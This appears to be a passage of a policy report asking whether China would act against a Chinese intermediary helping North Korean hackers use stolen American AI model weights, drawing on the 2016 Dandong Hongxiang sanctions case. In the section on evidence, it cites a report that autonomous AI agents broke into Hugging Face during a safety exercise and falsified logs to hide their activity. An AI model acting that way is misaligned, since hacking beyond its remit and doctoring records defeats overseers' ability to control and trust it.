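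American critics reject the explanation altogether. Wong said in 2020 that China had the resources to enforce sanctions in its coastal waters but "chooses not to", according to the South China Morning Post. *China's Violation of Sanctions Vis-à-Vis North Korea* (Chang, 2025) goes further and argues that Washington misunderstands China's top-down communist system. Evidence that local and central bodies have different interests weakens that argument as an account of the whole system, but it could still hold for the named agents. Limited capacity can explain an unchecked lorry or a missed ship, but not why police would ignore a man whose name, employer and city the United States had published.

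### China's own account

China says that it fulfils its UN obligations, punishes breaches under its own law when the evidence is verified, and does not recognise other countries' sanctions. Soon after the Liaoning police notice of 2016, Lü Chao, a scholar in Shenyang, told the Global Times that China had earnestly implemented all the existing sanctions. He said it was too early to draw conclusions about Ma's group and warned readers against Americans and South Koreans who would use the case to stir up trouble with North Korea. The last known official statement on the case came on 7 January 2017, when, according to Cathcart, the Foreign Ministry said that the investigation was "ongoing".

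This account fits more of the record than American officials usually acknowledge. It explains why the warehousing partnership caused no trouble before the UN listed Kwangson, why China closed joint ventures once a resolution required it, and why China saw nothing to punish in the sale of trucks that the buyer had certified were for timber. It also predicts that China will not act against conduct that breaks only American rules.

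The Foreign Trade Bank's agents and Sim Hyon Sop are the main problem for Beijing. They allegedly worked for banks on the UN list, and if they did, Resolution 2321 requires China to expel them. China can avoid that duty only by never determining who employed them.

China also helps decide how far the UN sanctions reach. In 2015 the Panel of Experts proposed adding 34 names connected with Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company already under UN sanctions. China indicated that it would not support listing people or organisations close to the North Korean government, according to a report quoted in *China’s Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea*. If China keeps such names off the list, it can later say truthfully that it has no UN duty to act against them.

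### How far the comparison reaches

No single explanation fits all thirteen cases. Relations with Washington and Pyongyang best explain why China was stricter in 2017 than in 2020. But China probably singled out Dandong Hongxiang more because of advance notice from American prosecutors, the UN listing of the company's partner bank and Ma's troubles in Liaoning. Only one case led to a public criminal investigation, so comparing the cases cannot show which of those three conditions mattered most or that any of them was necessary.

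The political conditions also occur together. In all five cases with a recent nuclear test, China was working with the United States and had rebuked North Korea. The five cases from 2020 onwards had no recent test, no such cooperation and no rebuke. The table therefore cannot show whether the tests, the cooperation or China's anger at Pyongyang led Beijing to act. That would require a case in which North Korea tested a nuclear weapon while China and the United States were at odds.

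The choice of cases also makes the American role look larger than it may be. Most are listed because Washington, the UN or reporters named a target. If Chinese police investigated a trader whom no foreigner had noticed, the case would be missing from the list, even though it would be the best evidence that China enforces the rules without outside pressure.

Even where nothing is known, China may have taken enforcement action. The freeze on Ma's investment became public because reporters checked Chinese government records, not because anyone in China announced it. Similar entries may exist for the firms of 2017, and a researcher with access to the company register could look for them. If the authorities froze Chi Yupeng's shares, for example, or a court convicted him without publicity, the question would be why China publicised the 2016 case but not the 2017 one.

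## Whether those conditions would hold for stolen AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards.

The US Treasury attributes the Lazarus Group's cryptocurrency thefts to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. Suppose that hackers working for the bureau also copy the weights of an American company's most capable model, and a Chinese intermediary company helps them use it by renting them servers in China or shipping AI chips across the Yalu. The conditions that probably singled out Dandong Hongxiang in 2016 were early notice from American prosecutors, a UN listing of its partner and its owner's political trouble. A theft of weights would meet the UN condition most easily.

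### What the UN resolutions cover

No UN resolution on North Korea mentions AI models. Resolution 1718 bans supplying the country with listed goods and technology useful for nuclear weapons, missiles and other weapons of mass destruction, and the Security Council later added dual-use items for conventional arms. "Technology" on such lists generally means the information needed to make or use a listed item, such as a centrifuge. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into that definition, even if it can answer questions about centrifuges. A model trained to design missiles would fit more easily.

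A broader clause in Resolution 2270 extends the ban to any item except food and medicine if a state determines that the item could directly help North Korea's armed forces. A model that is good at breaking into computers might qualify, but China would decide that for itself, as it does with suspected North Korean bankers.

Resolution 2321 bans scientific cooperation, except medical exchanges, with people who represent the North Korean state or have its official sponsorship. The theft itself falls outside the ban because the American company is not cooperating with the hackers. The ban more plausibly applies to a Chinese engineer who sets up the model for a North Korean agency. Joint work in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing needs the UN committee's approval case by case. In other fields, which would normally include AI, a state can allow the work if it decides that the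 work will not help the weapons programmes and notifies the committee in advance.

The asset freeze covers more than either ban because it depends on who the customer is. Resolution 2270 put the Reconnaissance General Bureau and Kwangson Bank on the UN list in March 2016. States must stop their citizens from making "economic resources" available to a listed body, and must freeze any that the body controls on their territory. The resolution defines the term to include intangible assets that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. Server time and a copy of the weights on a server in Shenyang both arguably meet that definition. But nobody is known to have tested this reading, and China has no published rule on financial sanctions from which a cloud company could learn of the duty.

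The clearest ban covers hardware. Resolution 2397 prohibits supplying North Korea with anything in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and integrated circuits. China announced its own ban in January 2018. A customs officer at Dandong could apply the ban to a shipment of AI chips without knowing which model they were for.

### Offences under Chinese law

Chinese police would have a stronger legal basis for action than in the case of Kwangson Bank, because one article of the Criminal Law describes the intermediary's business almost exactly. Article 287-2 punishes anyone who knows that others are using a network to commit crimes and supplies them with internet access, server hosting, online storage or payment services, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, a court can convict the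 helper while the main offender is still at large, provided it can confirm the main crime. Prosecutors could therefore bring a case against a company in Shenyang even if the hackers were in Pyongyang.

| What the intermediary does | UN rule | Possible Chinese offence |
|---|---|---|
| Ships servers or chips to North Korea | Ban on machinery and electrical equipment | Smuggling of prohibited exports (Article 151) |
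| Rents servers in China to the bureau | Asset freeze | Aiding network crime (Article 287-2) |
| Stores, sells or passes on the weights | Asset freeze, on a literal reading | Trade secret offences (Articles 219 and 219-1); concealing the proceeds of crime (Article 312) |
| Takes part in the break-in | None that deals with theft of data | Illegally obtaining computer data (Article 285) |

The trade secret offence covers people who use a secret, or let others use it, knowing it was stolen. Its wording does not limit protection to Chinese owners. Article 219-1, added in 2020, punishes anyone who steals or illegally supplies trade secrets for an organisation outside China, which could include a broker who obtains weights for Pyongyang. Under both offences, the American company would have to show that the weights were secret and that it had taken care to protect them, which would mean explaining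 some of its security to Chinese investigators.

In June 2026, Chinese regulators also explicitly extended trade secret protection to data and algorithms, according to Steptoe.

Export control law is less promising. It restricts listed items that leave China, and no entry is known to cover a stolen American model. In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Steptoe presents the proposal as part of an effort to stop China's own technology from leaving without official oversight. Applying the catalogue to model weights that North Korea stole outside China would require interpreting it more broadly than that purpose suggests.

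Most of these offences require proof that the intermediary knew what it was doing. A company that rented a few servers to a customer using a false Chinese identity could say it did not know who was using them or for what. That defence is weaker for someone who carried chips to North Korea, since he would at least have known the destination.

### What evidence would reach Beijing

American investigators could follow Dandong Hongxiang's dollars because every payment passed through an American bank, which kept a record. Copying a file involves no bank, though the victim's network may record that a terabyte was sent out and where it went. That first destination would probably be a rented or hijacked computer in a third country. From there the hackers could encrypt the data and forward it in pieces.

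Such records are also easier to tamper with than a bank's, because the intruder may be inside the system that keeps them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The trail would end in China. To see a Chinese data centre's records, American prosecutors would need to use the legal assistance agreement, under which, by their own count, 35 of 50 requests had produced no relevant bank records. They could use a subpoena instead only if the hosting company had a presence in the United States.

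Hardware purchases leave better traces. Someone has to pay for the chips and deliver them, and the payment may go through a bank or use a stablecoin whose issuer can identify and freeze it. But an invoice for servers does not show what runs on them. To prove that the model was stolen, an investigator would need the file or enough of the model's answers to compare with the original, and outsiders would get neither if North Koreans used the model privately.

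The closest recent case shows how hard it is to prove a foreign government's involvement, even with the suspect in custody. Ding Linwei, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files described Google's technology, and the case did not involve North Korea. According to Hà Nội Mới's *Mỹ trừng phạt 5 thực thể Trung Quốc*, a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

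The United States might not share even good evidence with Beijing. In 2016 American prosecutors reportedly took their evidence to China before publishing it, and Chinese police could act on it without gaining anything Washington wanted to keep from them. If the police seized a server with stolen weights on it, they would have a working copy of one of America's best models. American officials might ask them to destroy it but could not verify that they had. Because the United States restricts chip sales to stay ahead of China in AI, it might prefer not to tell Beijing where the copy was. The condition that best explains the 2016 investigation, that Washington shared its evidence, would then not hold.

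### Banks, cloud companies and chips

Threats to banks would still have some effect. A Chinese bank with American correspondent accounts would have the same reason to drop the intermediary as Bank of China had to close the Foreign Trade Bank's account in 2013. But the North Koreans could pay in yuan or stolen cryptocurrency, and closing a bank account would not stop them from running servers they already owned.

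Like large banks, large cloud companies have customers, suppliers and data centres abroad that American measures could reach. They would probably screen for North Korean users if Washington punished one of them as a warning to the rest. A small hosting company in Liaoning has no foreign business to protect, just as the small north-eastern bank that went on making cross-border transfers in 2013 had none. North Korean agents would be more likely to choose a supplier like that.

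The United States has already used up part of its leverage over chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips in data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures.

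A threat to withhold chips works only on a buyer who wants them and can still get them. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese orders for it were scarce because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about both, China still needs foreign chips but has decided to put up with the shortage, so a further threat would worry it less.

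Washington could instead offer to relax its limits on chip exports in return for action against an intermediary. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. But letting China buy better chips would be a large concession for one prosecution, and American officials who want to keep China behind in AI would object.

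China also has more ways to retaliate than it had in 2016. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States only until 27 January 2027. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January. American officials who threatened a Chinese cloud company that winter would have to consider that China could restore the ban by letting the suspension expire.

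Foreign companies caught in such a dispute face pressure from both governments. On 30 November three American agencies warned that companies complying with US sanctions or export controls could have their assets seized under some Chinese regulations. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the new rules did not target any particular country and accused Washington of double standards.

None of these measures gives the United States as much power as dollar access gave it over Chinese banks. A bank needed its correspondent accounts every day to do international business, but a Chinese data centre that already has its chips can run for years without American permission.

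### Hours to copy, years to respond

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter takes one byte. A line that carries a billion bits a second would transfer the file in about 2.2 hours. Hackers might go more slowly to avoid notice, but even at a hundredth of that speed they would finish in a little over nine days.

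The Chinese investigation came seven years after the United States listed Kwangson Bank in August 2009. Beijing can react faster than that, since the first known freeze followed within about a month of the American prosecutors' reported visits. But even a month would be far too late to stop someone from copying the weights if that took a few hours or days.

The United States was not quick in the Ding case either. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* dates his last known downloads to December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a court sentenced him in September 2026. In October 2026, nearly three years after he left Google, the State Department sanctioned the company he had founded.

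Speed matters more for weights than for money because a late response cannot undo the loss. Freezing a bank account stops its owner from spending the money, but if police seize a server, the hackers can restore the model from another copy, and neither the police nor the American company can be sure of having found every copy. Punishing the intermediary would not get the model back, though it might deter the next one.

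Cutting off hardware can still limit what a thief does with the stolen weights. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for a one-terabyte model and some working space. A small team could query the model on one server, but running thousands of copies at once, for example to search for weaknesses in many companies' networks, would take far more machines. Servers are also much easier to intercept than weights. A drive holding a terabyte fits in a pocket, while an eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws about ten kilowatts at full load.

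Chinese action months after the theft could therefore still be worthwhile if it closed a supply route for chips or shut down a rented data centre. It would work best against an operation that needed many servers and had to keep replacing them, and would achieve almost nothing against a single machine already in Pyongyang.

### Why Beijing might act, and why it might not

China has its own reasons to worry about North Korea having a stolen frontier model. North Korean hackers could remove the model's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software that Chinese banks and ministries also run. Because these hackers steal for money, wealthy Chinese companies could also be targets. The Lowy Institute's analysis suggests that China prefers to keep all trade with the North in channels it can watch and close. If so, a model running on hardware inside North Korea would also be unwelcome because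 Beijing could not turn it off.

By this reasoning, China would object more to chip shipments than to rented servers on its own territory, where its security services could monitor the users. It might well quietly block the shipments and tolerate the rentals, at least for a time.

Xi has also publicly committed himself to AI safety. When he met Trump on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He said their cooperation against drugs and telecommunications fraud had brought results and could go deeper. The cooperation against fraud is an encouraging precedent because such fraud often crosses borders and involves computers, but it also has many Chinese victims, whereas the victim of a weight theft would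 be an American company.

One reason Beijing might not act is that it could want the weights itself. Chinese developers compete with the company that lost them, and the state could easily get a copy held on a Chinese server. Chinese intelligence could benefit from the theft without taking part in it. Even if Beijing had planned none of this, officials who found the server might decide that studying it was more useful than announcing an arrest.

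Beijing may also see little added danger in North Korea having stolen weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. If so, North Korea could get a similar model by waiting, and open models would have overtaken the stolen one before a six-month Chinese investigation ended. But the lag in general ability may not apply to hacking, and four months could be enough time to do serious harm.

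A prosecution would also embarrass the Chinese government. It would confirm that a Chinese company had helped exploit stolen American AI, at a time when the government is denying that its industry depends on theft. And it would offend North Korea within months of Kim Jong Un's state visit.

The reasons for inaction look stronger in December 2026. They would weaken quickly if North Korean hackers used the model against Chinese targets, because police would then have Chinese victims and their own evidence, and would not need an American visit to start a case.

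### The Google sanctions of October 2026

The current dispute over Ding's former company suggests how the two governments would first respond to a theft of model weights. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded; the start-up investor MiraclePlus; and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft" of American trade secrets, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding had claimed that his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. MiraclePlus had allegedly given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

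The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the United States had used only once before and never against a Chinese entity. The law lets the government penalise a company that benefited from a theft without proving in court that it took part. The United States would probably start with a similar measure against our hypothetical intermediary, alongside the existing sanctions on North Korea.

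MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. It said that the sanctions came without prior communication and that it hoped to have them lifted through "candid communication". It is not publicly known whether American officials told Beijing in advance. If they did not, the case resembles those of 2017, which led to no known Chinese investigation.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. It expressed "firm opposition", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and attributed China's progress in AI to long-term research and investment. It said China's achievements had "nothing to do with" the alleged stealing of trade secrets. This response went beyond the usual objection to American jurisdiction by also disputing the allegation itself. In 2016 the Foreign Ministry had objected to the charges against Dandong Hongxiang without defending the company's conduct.

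On 26 October the ministry published draft rules on trade secrets, which were open for public comment until 24 November. If an investigation finds that a foreign entity has infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that endangers national interests or poses a "real threat" to them, officials could bar it from investing in or trading with China and bar its staff from entering the country. A foreign company could get the measures lifted by stopping the infringement or paying compensation. Steptoe notes that the rules would let officials act before any harm had occurred.

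These rules protect Chinese secrets from foreigners, so an American victim of North Korean hackers could not rely on them. The draft leaves unclear whether they cover secrets held by foreign companies in China. But they show that Beijing now treats technology theft as a matter of national security. American officials could point to that principle when asking China to act, though China could reply that each country protects its own secrets.

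Another case shows how forcefully Beijing acts when it regards AI technology as Chinese. When an American buyer wanted to acquire Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its headquarters to Singapore, the authorities barred its co-founders from leaving China while they reviewed the deal, then ordered it blocked. They have the legal powers and administrative capacity to do the same to an intermediary's owner, but it is unclear whether anyone in Beijing would want to use them for an American company's benefit.

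### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American officials may now have a more direct route to Beijing than prosecutors had in 2016. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May 2026, and officials held the first dialogue on it in September. China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

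The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but called the technology AI. Neither passage defines an incident or mentions theft.

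Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides were discussing rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

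A theft of weights by North Korea fits these descriptions poorly, partly because its hackers work for a state. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts VOA interviewed, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. In a weight theft, the model is what the hackers steal, and they could use it in an attack only later. Her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers. By that standard, the two sides might use the channel only after North Korea had done damage with the model.

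Bessent's reported wording is broader. He said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which includes the theft of an American model. But the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Warning Beijing which model was missing and where it might be would mean sending some of the most sensitive information the channel could carry.

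The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). It is not publicly known whether it took place. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

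Cooperation on North Korea had advanced even less. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, pledged in a joint declaration to discuss ways to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). That pledge falls short of the joint work on sanctions that preceded the Dandong Hongxiang case. North Korea had also not carried out a nuclear test since 2017. Of the 2016 conditions, only a UN listing would clearly be present in December 2026.

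### Signs that Beijing was treating it like Dandong Hongxiang

If such a theft happened, outsiders could compare China's response with what they were able to see in 2016.

| Step | Dandong Hongxiang, 2016 | The equivalent after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | US prosecutors reportedly visited Beijing twice | Credible reports of a visit, or of a message through the AI channel, before any US charges |
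| Asset freeze | Chinese records showed a freeze on Ma Xiaohong's investment | A freeze on the intermediary owner's shares in the company register |
| Police announcement | Liaoning police named the company and cited "economic crimes" | Police name the intermediary and an offence, such as aiding network crime |
| Link to UN sanctions | The Foreign Ministry cited Resolution 2270 | The Foreign Ministry cites the listing of the Reconnaissance General Bureau or the ban on hardware |

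If China forbade its companies to comply with US sanctions on the intermediary, or said the intermediary had done nothing wrong, that would count heavily against this reading. A complaint about long-arm jurisdiction would not, because China made one in 2016 while its police were investigating Dandong Hongxiang.

The share freeze would probably be the earliest sign, as it was in 2016. Anyone who suspected a company could check its entry in the register every few days, even if neither government had made an accusation.

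China could go further than it is known to have gone against Dandong Hongxiang. Police could announce a seizure of servers and let the American company help identify the model. Regulators could order cloud companies to check for North Korean customers, as the central bank reportedly ordered banks to refuse them in 2017. A court could publish a verdict. The order to cloud companies would do the most to limit use of the stolen model, and it could take effect without anyone in China admitting the theft.
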